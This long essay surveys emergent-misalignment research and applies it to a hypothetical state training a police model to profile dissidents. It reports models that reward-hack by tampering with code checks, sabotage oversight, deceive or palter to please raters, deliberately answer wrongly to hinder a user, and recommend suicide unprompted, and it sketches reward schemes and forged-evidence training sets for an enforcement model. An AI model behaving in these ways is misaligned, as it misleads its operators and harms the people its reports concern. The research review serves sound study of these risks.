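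Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, and varied between runs how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They hoped one run would produce a model that fitted the bad advice at least as well as the others but behaved better on unrelated questions. They found no meaningful case of this, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked more questions. This fits the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach. But Zhang and colleagues point out that all the runs may have ended up at the same solution, so the search does not rule out a better one.

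Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, treat the effect as ordinary generalisation, in which a lesson carries over most strongly to whatever resembles the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training requests and averaged the activations to get a single point c, the centre of the training data. For a new request with activations x, they computed the distance

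d = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

which is 0 when x and c point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If c = (1, 0) and x = (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 0.4. They then fine-tuned the model on the bad examples and had it answer 822 requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 for benign to 100 for evil.

Requests further from the training data tended to get less evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings), compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. A developer could therefore use the original model to predict which kinds of request will get the worst answers after training. Predictions for single requests would be less accurate than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups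 of up to 20 requests before calculating the correlation. They also reported results from each model's best layer, although the pattern held across many layers.

Li and colleagues use these results to dispute the persona account. They argue that if bad training gave a model a generally evil character, its answers should be evil whatever the subject. But distance from the training data was strongly related to how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. It had no consistent relation when the researchers instructed some of the original models to be evil without fine-tuning them.

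They also dispute an earlier claim that misaligned models share an internal direction of misalignment. They fine-tuned a model called Olmo on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Deleting the misalignment direction found in this model cut the rate to 1.3%, but deleting the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

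These objections are strongest against a crude version of the persona account, in which every badly trained model takes on the same bad persona. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets strengthened different features and led to different kinds of bad behaviour. For instance, models trained on flawed code were more likely to talk about wanting control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Li and colleagues did not test the argument about stability or the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The accounts may also be compatible. Training could strengthen a toxic persona because that is the easiest solution, and the persona could still appear mostly on requests that resemble the training data.

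For a government, the main practical difference is where to look for the damage. If similarity to the training data matters most, a model trained on bad case summaries would be least reliable on case summaries. It might respond sensibly on everything else, so a test based on general conversation would reveal few problems.

### The trouble with measuring it

Most studies use another model to judge whether an answer is misaligned, and the result depends on seemingly minor details. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also point out that many studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

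Harmless training data can produce some misalignment by these measures. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers that people posted on a question-and-answer website. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment than those with the most upvotes, but both caused some. One possible reason is that any further training can make a model forget part of what it learned before. Without a matched control, a study cannot separate this forgetting from the effect of the bad examples.

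In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push a model into misalignment and back.

### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to address several of these problems. They fine-tuned eight downloadable models on each of thirteen sets of bad examples, producing 104 models, and tested these on 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers. They left out test questions on the same subject as the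 training data, so a model trained on flawed code was not tested on writing malware. Two judges from different companies scored the answers, and the researchers measured skill separately.

The results support the claim that bad examples cause the change. On EMERGE's scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models trained on bad examples moved by 0.233 on average, while the matched controls moved by −0.023, a slight improvement. The exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B, which moved by 0.275 after training on secure code, so some of the apparent emergent misalignment in that model may come from training on code of any kind.

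The scale needs some care. If r is the share of answers that show a behaviour before training and r′ is the share afterwards, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the rise as a fraction of the room there was to rise. It makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it can also make a modest change look large. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to 70.3% of the deception questions, which left 29.7 points of room. Its rate rose by 12.3 points, and its score is a little over 0.4. The plain rates give a better idea of what an operator would see. The table below shows each model's starting rate, with the average change over the thirteen datasets in brackets, in percentage points.

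| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% (+27.3) | 30.5% (+50.5) | 20.4% (+35.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% (+23.7) | 18.1% (+33.4) | 18.7% (+10.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% (+17.8) | 34.8% (+20.1) | 25.7% (+16.7) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% (+35.3) | 31.8% (+14.0) | 38.1% (+7.1) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% (+34.5) | 45.7% (+15.3) | 47.8% (+0.6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% (+14.1) | 27.7% (+18.7) | 19.5% (+13.8) |
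| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% (+12.3) | 22.7% (+0.1) | 5.8% (+1.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% (+0.2) | 23.5% (+0.2) | 11.2% (0.0) |

Averaged over the eight models, deception rose by about 21 points, hallucination by 19 and sycophancy by 11. The gap between deception and hallucination is much wider on EMERGE's own scale, at 0.43 compared with 0.27, mainly because deception started high.

The deception questions press a model to deny something that it knows or has just been told is true. The high starting rates suggest that many models give in to such pressure without any bad training. Gupta and colleagues criticise the source of these questions, a benchmark called MASK, because its role-play blurs the line between deceiving someone and following instructions. An office that orders forged obituaries might count some of these "deceptive" answers as obedience. The judges also agreed least with humans on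 deception, scoring 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, although each figure rests on only about two dozen answers. The bad examples probably do make models more likely to state falsehoods under pressure, but these results don't show that a model would lie to its operator unprompted.

The evidence on hallucination is firmer, because the judges could compare each answer with a known correct one and agreed better with the human. Half the questions come from TruthfulQA, on which edited models also tend to do worse. Across all the models, loss of skill explained little of the change in hallucination, and the matched controls hardly changed. Lost knowledge can still make a model do worse on such questions, and Ministral, which had the largest rise in hallucination, also lost 6.7 points on the separate tests of skill. The questions are about general knowledge,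 so the results do not show how often a model would invent something while summarising a file it was given.

Sycophancy had the smallest average increase of the three, and the increase varied by type. The models became more likely to adjust their answers to a user's stated politics (0.25) and to agree with a wrong answer the user had proposed (0.13). They were no more likely to back down from a correct answer when the user challenged it. The officer in Orsk's case, who mentions that he expects to charge her, most resembles the user who states their politics.

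### Why one overall rate can mislead

Domingues and colleagues also put the eight original questions from Betley and colleagues to all 104 models. The resulting rate correlated strongly with the average EMERGE score (rank correlation 0.84), so it was a good guide to the overall amount of change, but a poor one to which behaviours had changed. Models trained on flawed code and models trained on wrong mathematics both scored 0.00 on the eight questions, averaged across the eight original models. Yet the code-trained models had become more discriminatory, with a score of 0.18, and the mathematics-trained models more deceptive, with a score of 0.31.

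Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and most of the largest differences were in deception. That rate accounted for 77% of the variation in hallucination, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. A ministry comparing two retrained models could therefore see the same reassuring score for both and learn little about which was more likely to state falsehoods or flatter its officers.

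Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks, for instance by passing the automatic check without solving the problem. These models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, which looks for malicious or illegal suggestions, but other tests showed that they had become more deceptive, more prone to making things up and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Newer and stronger models

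The evidence on whether more capable models are more vulnerable is mixed. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in OpenAI's weaker models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1, which suggests the problem grows with ability. In EMERGE, size made no clear difference, and the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, seem to have barely picked up the bad behaviour they were trained on, so there may have been little to spread, and the results don't show that they are resistant. One of the thirteen datasets trained the models directly to hallucinate. On new subjects, the hallucination scores of the six older models rose by between 0.48 and 0.995, while Gemma-4-31B's rose by 0.01 and Qwen3.8-27B's did not change. This comparison rests on only 23 questions.

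Domingues and colleagues offer a technical reason for Qwen3.8-27B's result. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. Because of the model's unusual design, their version of LoRA left much of it unmodified. A government that trained the same model more thoroughly might get a different result. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate did rise by 12.3 points, but its hallucination and sycophancy rates barely changed.

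EMERGE covers only models that anyone can download, so it includes none of the strongest commercial models of 2026. This omission matters less for police use, because a police force that wants to retrain a model on its own machines needs one it can download. The size of the models is a more serious limit, since the largest has 70 billion weights, about a tenth as many as the full version of DeepSeek-R1.

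## Whether training for obedience has the same effect

Most of the training sets that produce emergent misalignment teach a model to harm its user, for example by slipping security flaws into the user's code. They are poor evidence about what happens when a government trains a model to obey, because a model that profiles a dissident on police orders is doing what its user asked and harming someone else. There is less evidence about obedience training, but it suggests that learning to accept harmful orders does not usually make a model broadly malicious, though it can have smaller side effects. It also suggests that some kinds of police training would be much riskier than training for obedience alone.

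Training a model to accept orders is easy to confuse with training it on flawed data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, warn that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. But they trained their models on flawed code and medical data, not on accepting orders, so they did not test this example.

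### Two controls with a willing user

Betley and colleagues trained two sets of control models in ways that come closer to training for obedience. They trained one set directly to accept harmful requests, using a method that other researchers had published for breaking safety training.

The compliance-trained models carried out openly harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment as the models trained on flawed code. Those models typically still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. A government that chose its training examples badly could therefore get a model that is malicious and still refuses openly harmful orders.

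The other control models learned from the same flawed code as the misaligned ones, and only the users' messages differed. In the control set, the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. These models did not show similar misalignment either.

Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's perceived intent causes the effect, and not just the content of its messages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a version of this idea in which training examples serve as evidence about what kind of author wrote them. Suppose there are only two kinds of assistant, honest and malicious, and before training the odds are 99 to 1 that the model acts as the honest one. The honest assistant puts an unrequested security hole in code one time in 100, and the malicious one 90 times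 in 100. A single flawed answer then raises the probability of the malicious assistant from 1% to about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%. If the user asked for the hole, both assistants would supply it equally often, so the probability would stay at 1%. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but it may have a similar result.

An experiment on a different problem fits this account. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took training data that would teach a model an unwanted behaviour and rewrote the prompts to explicitly ask for it. In all four settings, models trained on the rewritten data learned less of the behaviour. The most effective prompts were those that most strongly elicited the behaviour before training. This makes sense if training has little left to change when the prompt already makes the bad answer likely.

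The account is fairly reassuring when applied to the police. When an officer orders a profile of a dissident and gets an accurate one, the example doesn't suggest an assistant that works against the officer, though it does suggest one that is willing to help persecute people. The flawed code for a programming course is weak evidence about the effect of training that willingness, because the user's purpose was harmless. But the compliance-trained models had learned to help with harmful purposes and still did not become broadly misaligned. In both control sets, users got what they had asked for, which probably protected the models.

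### Objections and retests

In the *Peer Review File*, published by *Nature*, one referee of the paper noted that a handful of examples can be enough to compromise a model's safety, and asked whether most such attacks are therefore also cases of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues replied that the attacks make a model easier to misuse without making it malicious. A model trained to comply with some harmful requests also complies with similar ones, whereas a model trained on flawed code misbehaves on subjects unrelated to code. The referee still found their use of the word "safety" too broad, and they dropped the phrase. The referee recommended publication.

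Another, more skeptical referee argued that nobody should be surprised when narrow training undoes safety training in general, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a single direction controls refusals. Betley and colleagues answered that refusing harmful requests is different from giving malicious answers to harmless ones. Their results support this distinction. The models trained on flawed code mostly kept refusing harmful requests, so the training cannot have caused the malicious answers simply by removing refusals.

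Part of the disagreement is about what counts as emergent misalignment. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper on removing refusals one subject at a time, found that training two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests about safety also made them refuse less on unrelated subjects such as bias. The paper calls this emergent misalignment, but the behavior that spread was compliance. A ruler might not want even that, because a model retrained to profile dissidents may also help an officer track down his former wife.

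The sceptical referee also doubted the explanation based on intent, suggesting that the models trained on requested code might only be responding to strong signs of a harmless setting. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that the setting does matter but, more worryingly, that signs of a harmless setting can bring out misaligned answers. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the requested flawed code and asked it the eight standard questions, it gave almost no misaligned answers. They then put the same questions in a message about preparing materials for a class, which said that the request was for legitimate purposes and that the answer would contain no intentional errors. On average, 7.1% of the answers were now misaligned, and the rate was much higher on some questions. Asked about gender roles, for instance, the model replied that women belong in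 the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording.

So in GPT-4.1 the open request had confined most of the misalignment to messages that looked like the training data, rather than preventing it. The same test on GPT-4o found only 0.3% misalignment, too little for a firm conclusion about that model. Dubiński and colleagues did not retest models trained to accept harmful requests, so Betley's more relevant control still stands, but it has not been checked in the same way. That missing test matters for police work, because an enforcement model would mostly handle requests that look like its training data.

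Nadaf compared requested and unrequested flawed code in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and looked at the very start of training. For each test question he prepared a misaligned answer and an aligned one of similar length, and measured the model's preference between them:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

If the two logarithms are −20 and −12, M is −8, and a rise to −6 means the model has moved towards the misaligned answer. Nadaf then worked out the first adjustment u that training would make to the weights, and multiplied it by the slope of M:

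R = ∇M · u

A positive R means the first step pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Over 75 test questions, R was higher for unrequested flawed code than for requested flawed code 69% of the time, and the average difference was about 7% of the push they shared. The code was identical, so the wording of the requests must have caused the difference. However, the difference is small, and a first step on harmless chat pushed the model at least as hard as a step on flawed code. The measure is useful for little beyond comparing two versions of the same data.

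The difference had disappeared by the end of training. Models trained on unrequested flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. The rate was, if anything, higher for models trained on requested flawed code, at 4.5% to 8.0%.

This is a weak objection to the perceived-intent account, because flawed code barely affects models of this size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 downloadable models on it and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. When the main effect is so small, comparing it with a control shows little. One of the two was DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, so a government that can afford to run the largest downloadable models has more reason to care about the perceived-intent account than a provincial police department does.

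### What OpenAI rewarded

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that reinforcement learning produced the most emergent misalignment in a helpful-only version of o3-mini. This result can look like evidence that training the model to obey had made it malicious.

In this experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the model for code and for advice on health, law and car maintenance, and a grader gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. These scores did not reward obedience, because someone who asks about a brake fault wants the right answer. Both the ordinary o3-mini and the helpful-only version went through this training. The experiment shows that a helpful-only model reacts more strongly to bad rewards, but it does not show what helpful-only training does by itself. The helpful-only version was also not perfectly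 obedient, since it still refused requests in some areas.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies. Training can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally, and a model without safety training probably writes malicious replies more often. When a model learns from example answers, those answers don't depend on what it would have written. This fits their finding that the helpful-only GPT-4o, which learned from examples, was no more susceptible than the ordinary one.

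More direct evidence comes from the helpful-only GPT-4o before it had any bad training. OpenAI had filtered refusals out of its training data and then rewarded it for answering every request, including requests for cruel insults and instructions on self-harm. On 44 test questions, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. In about half of these, a user had asked how to handle an everyday problem and the model recommended suicide, with detailed instructions. Most of the others were reckless instructions for dangerous activities or unrequested insults. Wang and colleagues think the helpful-only training probably caused this.

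This fault is serious in a chatbot, but narrow. The model produced unasked the kind of material it had learned to supply on request, but it did not give malicious answers to other questions. Similarly, an enforcement model that had learned to write accusations whenever an officer ordered one might start adding them to files when the officer wanted only a summary. That is a guess from one model, and Wang and colleagues do not know how common the pattern is.

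They did find that further training could make it worse. When they fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless human-written text, its rate of misaligned answers rose to as much as three times the original level, almost entirely on the same few subjects. A police force that trains a model to obey and then on ordinary paperwork could therefore strengthen a fault left by the obedience training, even if the paperwork is accurate. This would be separate from the loss of skill Halloran measured after compliance training.

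### Paying a model by the arrest

A government could also train an enforcement model with rewards, but it would have to choose what to reward. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. In Wang and colleagues' programming experiments, for example, one of the models that learned to cheat was a version of o3-mini whose grader did not detect when the model tampered with the automatic check on its code. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, almost never tried to cheat.

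Although its answers on the main misalignment test still showed no misalignment, the cheating model became more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Both behaviors increased as training went on, while in the comparison model they declined. GPT-4o developed the same behaviors after training on 6,000 written examples of cheating, and also became more likely to invent facts about events it could not know of, but the version of o3-mini did not.

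Other teams have reported broader effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the training led to emergent misalignment, some of which survived later safety training but appeared only in certain contexts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable substantially reduced the misalignment. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which examples of reward hacking had little or no effect on two Qwen models.

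None of these experiments involved police work, but it is easy to see how a police force could set up the same problem. Suppose a ministry gives a screening model a points for each flagged post that officers confirm as a call to an illegal march, and takes away b points for each one they reject. If a post has probability p of being confirmed, flagging it earns ap − b(1 − p) points on average. Flagging therefore pays whenever

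p > b / (a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the model does best by flagging only posts with at least an 80% chance of being confirmed. If the ministry counts only confirmed flags, b is zero, and the model does best by flagging every post with any chance of being confirmed. A penalty also works only if officers reject bad flags. If overruling the software takes extra paperwork, as it does for Shanghai's prosecutors, officers may confirm nearly everything, and the model would then get almost as much reward for flagging an innocent person as for flagging a guilty one.

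Rewarding a model for arrests would similarly push it to distort its reports. In Orsk's case, mentioning where her phone was makes an arrest less likely, so the model would gradually learn to leave that out. If the ruler only wants to frighten people and does not care whom the police arrest, the model is doing what he wants. But if he wants to find the people who organise marches, the model is learning to mislead his officers, which looks much more like the programming experiments than like simple obedience.

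The Anthropic result suggests that the ministry could partly remedy the problem by openly telling the model to flag as many people as possible, guilty or not. But a ministry that wants to believe its own arrest figures is unlikely to put that instruction in writing.

### Three training sets for an enforcement model

The experiments support a rough ranking of what a government might train on. It is inferred, because the experiments covered code, advice and general harmful requests, not these police tasks.

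Training a model on accurate reports about dissidents, written on an officer's orders, probably carries the lowest risk of broad misalignment. It resembles Betley's compliance training, in which the model helps the user harm other people without deceiving the user. The most likely side effects are those of the helpful-only GPT-4o, such as accusations that nobody requested. If the force instead uses old reports in which officers exaggerated the threat to impress their superiors, the risk rises because the examples involve deceiving the reader.

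When the evidence is fabricated, how the force prepares the training examples matters a great deal. Suppose the force forges a chat message in which Orsk invites her friends to the march. If the training example includes an officer's order to forge it, the example resembles the flawed code that a user requested, because the officer knows the message is false. But forgers seldom keep such orders on file. If the force trains on finished case files, the example becomes a request to summarize the evidence, followed by a summary that includes an invented message. That is much closer to the original flawed code, in which the user asks for honest work and gets something harmful.

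Deceptive advice to citizens is probably the most dangerous of the three. Suppose a government trains its legal helpline model to tell people under arrest that they have no right to a lawyer when they do. Each training example would pair an ordinary question with a false answer that harms the person asking. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with this sort of material, including wrong answers about the law. Including an open instruction from the ministry in every training example might reduce the effect, as it did for Wichers and colleagues, but the model would still be practising how to deceive the person it is talking to.

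A ruler who mainly cares about the reports his officers receive might rank the last two the other way round. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a 2026 study, found that how far misalignment carries over depends more on the similarity of the task than of the subject. Models trained to be bad tutors remained bad tutors on other subjects, but their misbehaviour fell sharply on other kinds of task. Li and colleagues likewise found the most evil answers on requests close to the training data. A model trained to mislead callers to a helpline might therefore do most of its harm there and write fairly sound case summaries, whereas a model trained on case files with invented evidence would be practising deception in the documents that officers rely on.

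## Whether the model still tells its operator the truth

A model may give an officer a false summary because it misunderstood the file, or because it understood the file and wrote something else. Fine-tuning on bad examples usually makes models less honest on tests for the second fault. Training a model to satisfy the person it talks to can reduce its honesty much more. In several experiments, the model still had the right information but stopped reporting it. Most of the models were small, and none had been trained only to accept harmful orders, so the results apply to obedience training only by analogy.

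### Asking the same thing twice

In the usual honesty test, researchers ask a model about the same fact twice. They first ask plainly, and treat the answer as what the model believes. They then ask again inside a story that gives the model a reason to say something else. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, write x for the plain question, x′ for the question under pressure and M for the model. The model is dishonest if

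M(x′) ≠ M(x)

where M(x) is its belief. In one of their examples, a model has information that a product may contain harmful substances, and tells a customer that the product is healthy.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so the test separates honesty from accuracy. The model that misread the date in Orsk's file is therefore honest but wrong, while the one that gave a false account of her phone is dishonest.

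MASK, the benchmark that supplied EMERGE's deception questions, works this way and gives a model a higher honesty score the less it contradicts itself. Another benchmark, DeceptionBench, also has the model write out its reasoning, and counts an answer as deceptive when the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts it.

A model that lies in these tests may be treating the scene as fiction, with no intention of fooling anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines this problem using Google's models. One MASK question casts the model as a secret service agent under the White House who has to tell the president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering expression, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked several models whether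 such instructions were likely to turn up in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

A story can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and found this belief very hard to correct. A model in that state gives a false answer that is consistent with its beliefs. An officer's remark that he expects to charge Orsk might similarly lead the model to read the whole file as evidence against her.

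Role-play makes a single MASK score hard to interpret. It is less of a problem when researchers ask a model the same questions before and after training, because both versions face the same implausible stories. Even then, a lower score could mean the training made the model more willing to role-play.

### A few bad examples among many good ones

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on flawed code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and compared the resulting models with ones trained on correct answers in the same fields. On the MASK questions that supply the model with the relevant fact, the model trained on correct mathematics scored 56.9 for honesty and the one trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3. The corresponding scores for medical advice were 55.1 and 38.0. But training on wrong mathematics did not lower honesty on the questions about spreading disinformation.

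Their next experiment is more realistic, since no police force would knowingly train a model entirely on wrong answers. They mixed bad medical advice into a standard set of about 10,000 ordinary instructions with good answers. When the bad advice was only 1% of the ordinary data, or roughly 100 examples, honesty scores fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the original models. Training on the ordinary instructions alone had made Llama more honest than the original model, so fine-tuning does not reduce honesty by itself.

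The two models also differed on DeceptionBench. Hu and colleagues conclude that deception clearly rose in Qwen when 2% of the examples were bad, but in Llama only when about 30% were. The table shows the share of deceptive answers.

| Bad examples, relative to ordinary data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | – |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
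| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | – | 30.6% |
| 50% | – | 26.7% |

Qwen's rate of deceptive answers rises steadily, but the 30% threshold for Llama is doubtful because Llama's rate fell almost to its starting level when the share of bad examples reached 50%. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise at 2% amounts to about seven more deceptive answers, and most of Llama's ups and downs could be due to chance. The drop in Qwen's honesty score on MASK is more striking.

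Neither model consistently lost skill, and Qwen scored higher on general knowledge with 5% bad examples than with none. A ministry that checked a retrained model with ordinary exams would have found nothing wrong. It would also find it hard to keep its training data clean enough, since in most archives of old case summaries, more than one in a hundred misleads the reader. It is unknown whether such summaries would have the same effect as bad medical advice.

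A larger model shows a similar loss of honesty. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its MASK honesty score was 46.2%, compared with 56.3% for the original. Even the original, a good commercial model, was dishonest in over 40% of cases under this kind of pressure, so a government that does not fine-tune its model does not get a reliably honest one either.

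### When refusing is the reason for lying

Removing a model's refusals could even make it more truthful to its operator, because a model that objects to a task but has to answer may deliberately give a bad answer. Smith and colleagues describe a test by Kretschmar and colleagues in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply only with a letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to hinder him.

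Smith and colleagues doubt that this is real deception, since the model revealed what it was doing. They think it was trying to compromise between refusing and following the formatting instruction. But if a police officer had set up his software to record only the letter, the file would still contain a wrong answer. The softened summaries from the Swiss court's original model were a milder case.

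Training a model to obey could make it more or less honest with its operator. A model that no longer objects to profiling dissidents has one less reason to sabotage the profile. But if it has learned to please the officer instead of objecting, it has a new reason to mislead him.

### Training for a satisfied customer

An obedient enforcement model has learned to give the response its superior wants, and an officer usually wants more than compliance. He also wants the suspect to be guilty and the operation to have gone well, so the model may tell him so even when it's false. Obedience training is therefore probably closer to training a model to please than to training it to harm, at least when the ministry uses officers' ratings as the reward.

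The ratings could reward false reports. Suppose officers give 3 points to an honest report that disappoints them, 5 to a pleasing report they believe, and 1 to a pleasing report they discover to be false. If they discover a fraction c of the false reports before rating them, a false report earns 5(1 − c) + c = 5 − 4c points on average. That is more than 3 when c is below one half, so the training favours false reports over disappointing honest ones if officers catch fewer than half of the false ones in time.

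Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what happens when a model learns from ratings of this kind. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for what people say when they don't care whether it is true, unlike liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

The main experiment was set in an imaginary shop, where a customer who could see only the prices asked a model for a product with some feature, such as support for 5G. The researchers controlled what the model knew about the cheapest product. In a third of the 3,600 cases they told the model that the product had the feature, in another third they told it that the product did not, and in the rest they told it nothing about the feature. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

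| What the model knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before | After | Gave the accurate answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Customers gave more than 80% of the trained model's answers the top rating, but its "yes" had become little more reliable than answering "yes" every time. Since the three cases were equally common, a "yes" from the original model was right about 73% of the time, compared with about 39% for the trained model. Always answering "yes" would have been right 33% of the time.

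The middle row may be the most worrying for a police force. Investigators often have no information on the point that matters, and a good analyst admits it. If the same training had the same effect on an enforcement model, and an officer asked whether a suspect had been at a march when the file did not settle it, the model would nearly always give the answer the officer hoped for.

Liang and colleagues also built an index of indifference to truth. For a set of statements, let p be the probability the model privately gives to each being true, and let y be 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The researchers estimated p from the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice question. The index is

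BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p of the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average p of those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it asserts. The quantity r is the correlation between what the model believes and what it claims.

If four statements have p equal to 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that asserts the first two and denies the others has r of about 0.95 and an index of 0.05. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the average p is 0.5 for both the asserted and the denied statements, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it asserts only the two it thinks false, r is about −0.95 and the index is again 0.05. An operator who noticed this could use the last model by believing the opposite of whatever it wrote, but he could not use the model whose index is 1. Training for satisfaction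 raised the index by 0.285.

The training also made the model palter much more often in the shop, which means it misled customers with statements that were literally true. The harm this did to customers nearly doubled, and by the end it exceeded the harm done by unsupported claims. In Orsk's file, a model that palters would write that she had invited friends for a walk on the day of the march, and would leave out the phone. A clerk who checked every sentence of the summary against the file would find no mistake.

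Several limitations weaken these results somewhat. The trained models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, date from 2023 and 2024 and are tiny and weak by the standards of late 2026. Training rewarded only the customer's immediate satisfaction, while companies normally reward accuracy and other things too. In broader tests outside the shop, empty phrases, vague wording, paltering and unsupported claims each became more common by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. People also disagreed a lot about which answers contained these faults, although the automatic judge's ratings usually matched the majority's.

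Larger models showed a related weakness without further training. Liang and colleagues told several 2024 models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. All four faults became more common. Unsupported claims rose by about 26 points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These faults hurt the user and presumably served the institution. But a police force contains both parties. If the ministry's standing instructions stress arrest targets and an officer asks how strong the evidence is, the officer is in the user's position.

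Hu and colleagues also studied satisfaction in a setting a little closer to real use. They had Llama-3.1-8B act as a therapist in 50 kinds of situation, while another model played the clients and rated the conversations. They then trained the therapist on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. Some clients were benign and others had harmful wishes or biased views. In one scenario, an office worker with a history of alcoholism has an urge to go drinking. After training on ratings from benign clients only, the therapist gave deceptive answers to 27.9% of the DeceptionBench questions, about the same as before training. The rate was 30.5% with 10% biased clients, 33.5% with half, and 36.5% with biased clients only.

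The first step is too small to mean much on a test of that size, but the overall rise suggests that what the raters want matters, not just the use of ratings. A ministry whose officers want to know the truth might train a model on their ratings without much harm, but the risk would be greater if many of them wanted an excuse to make arrests.

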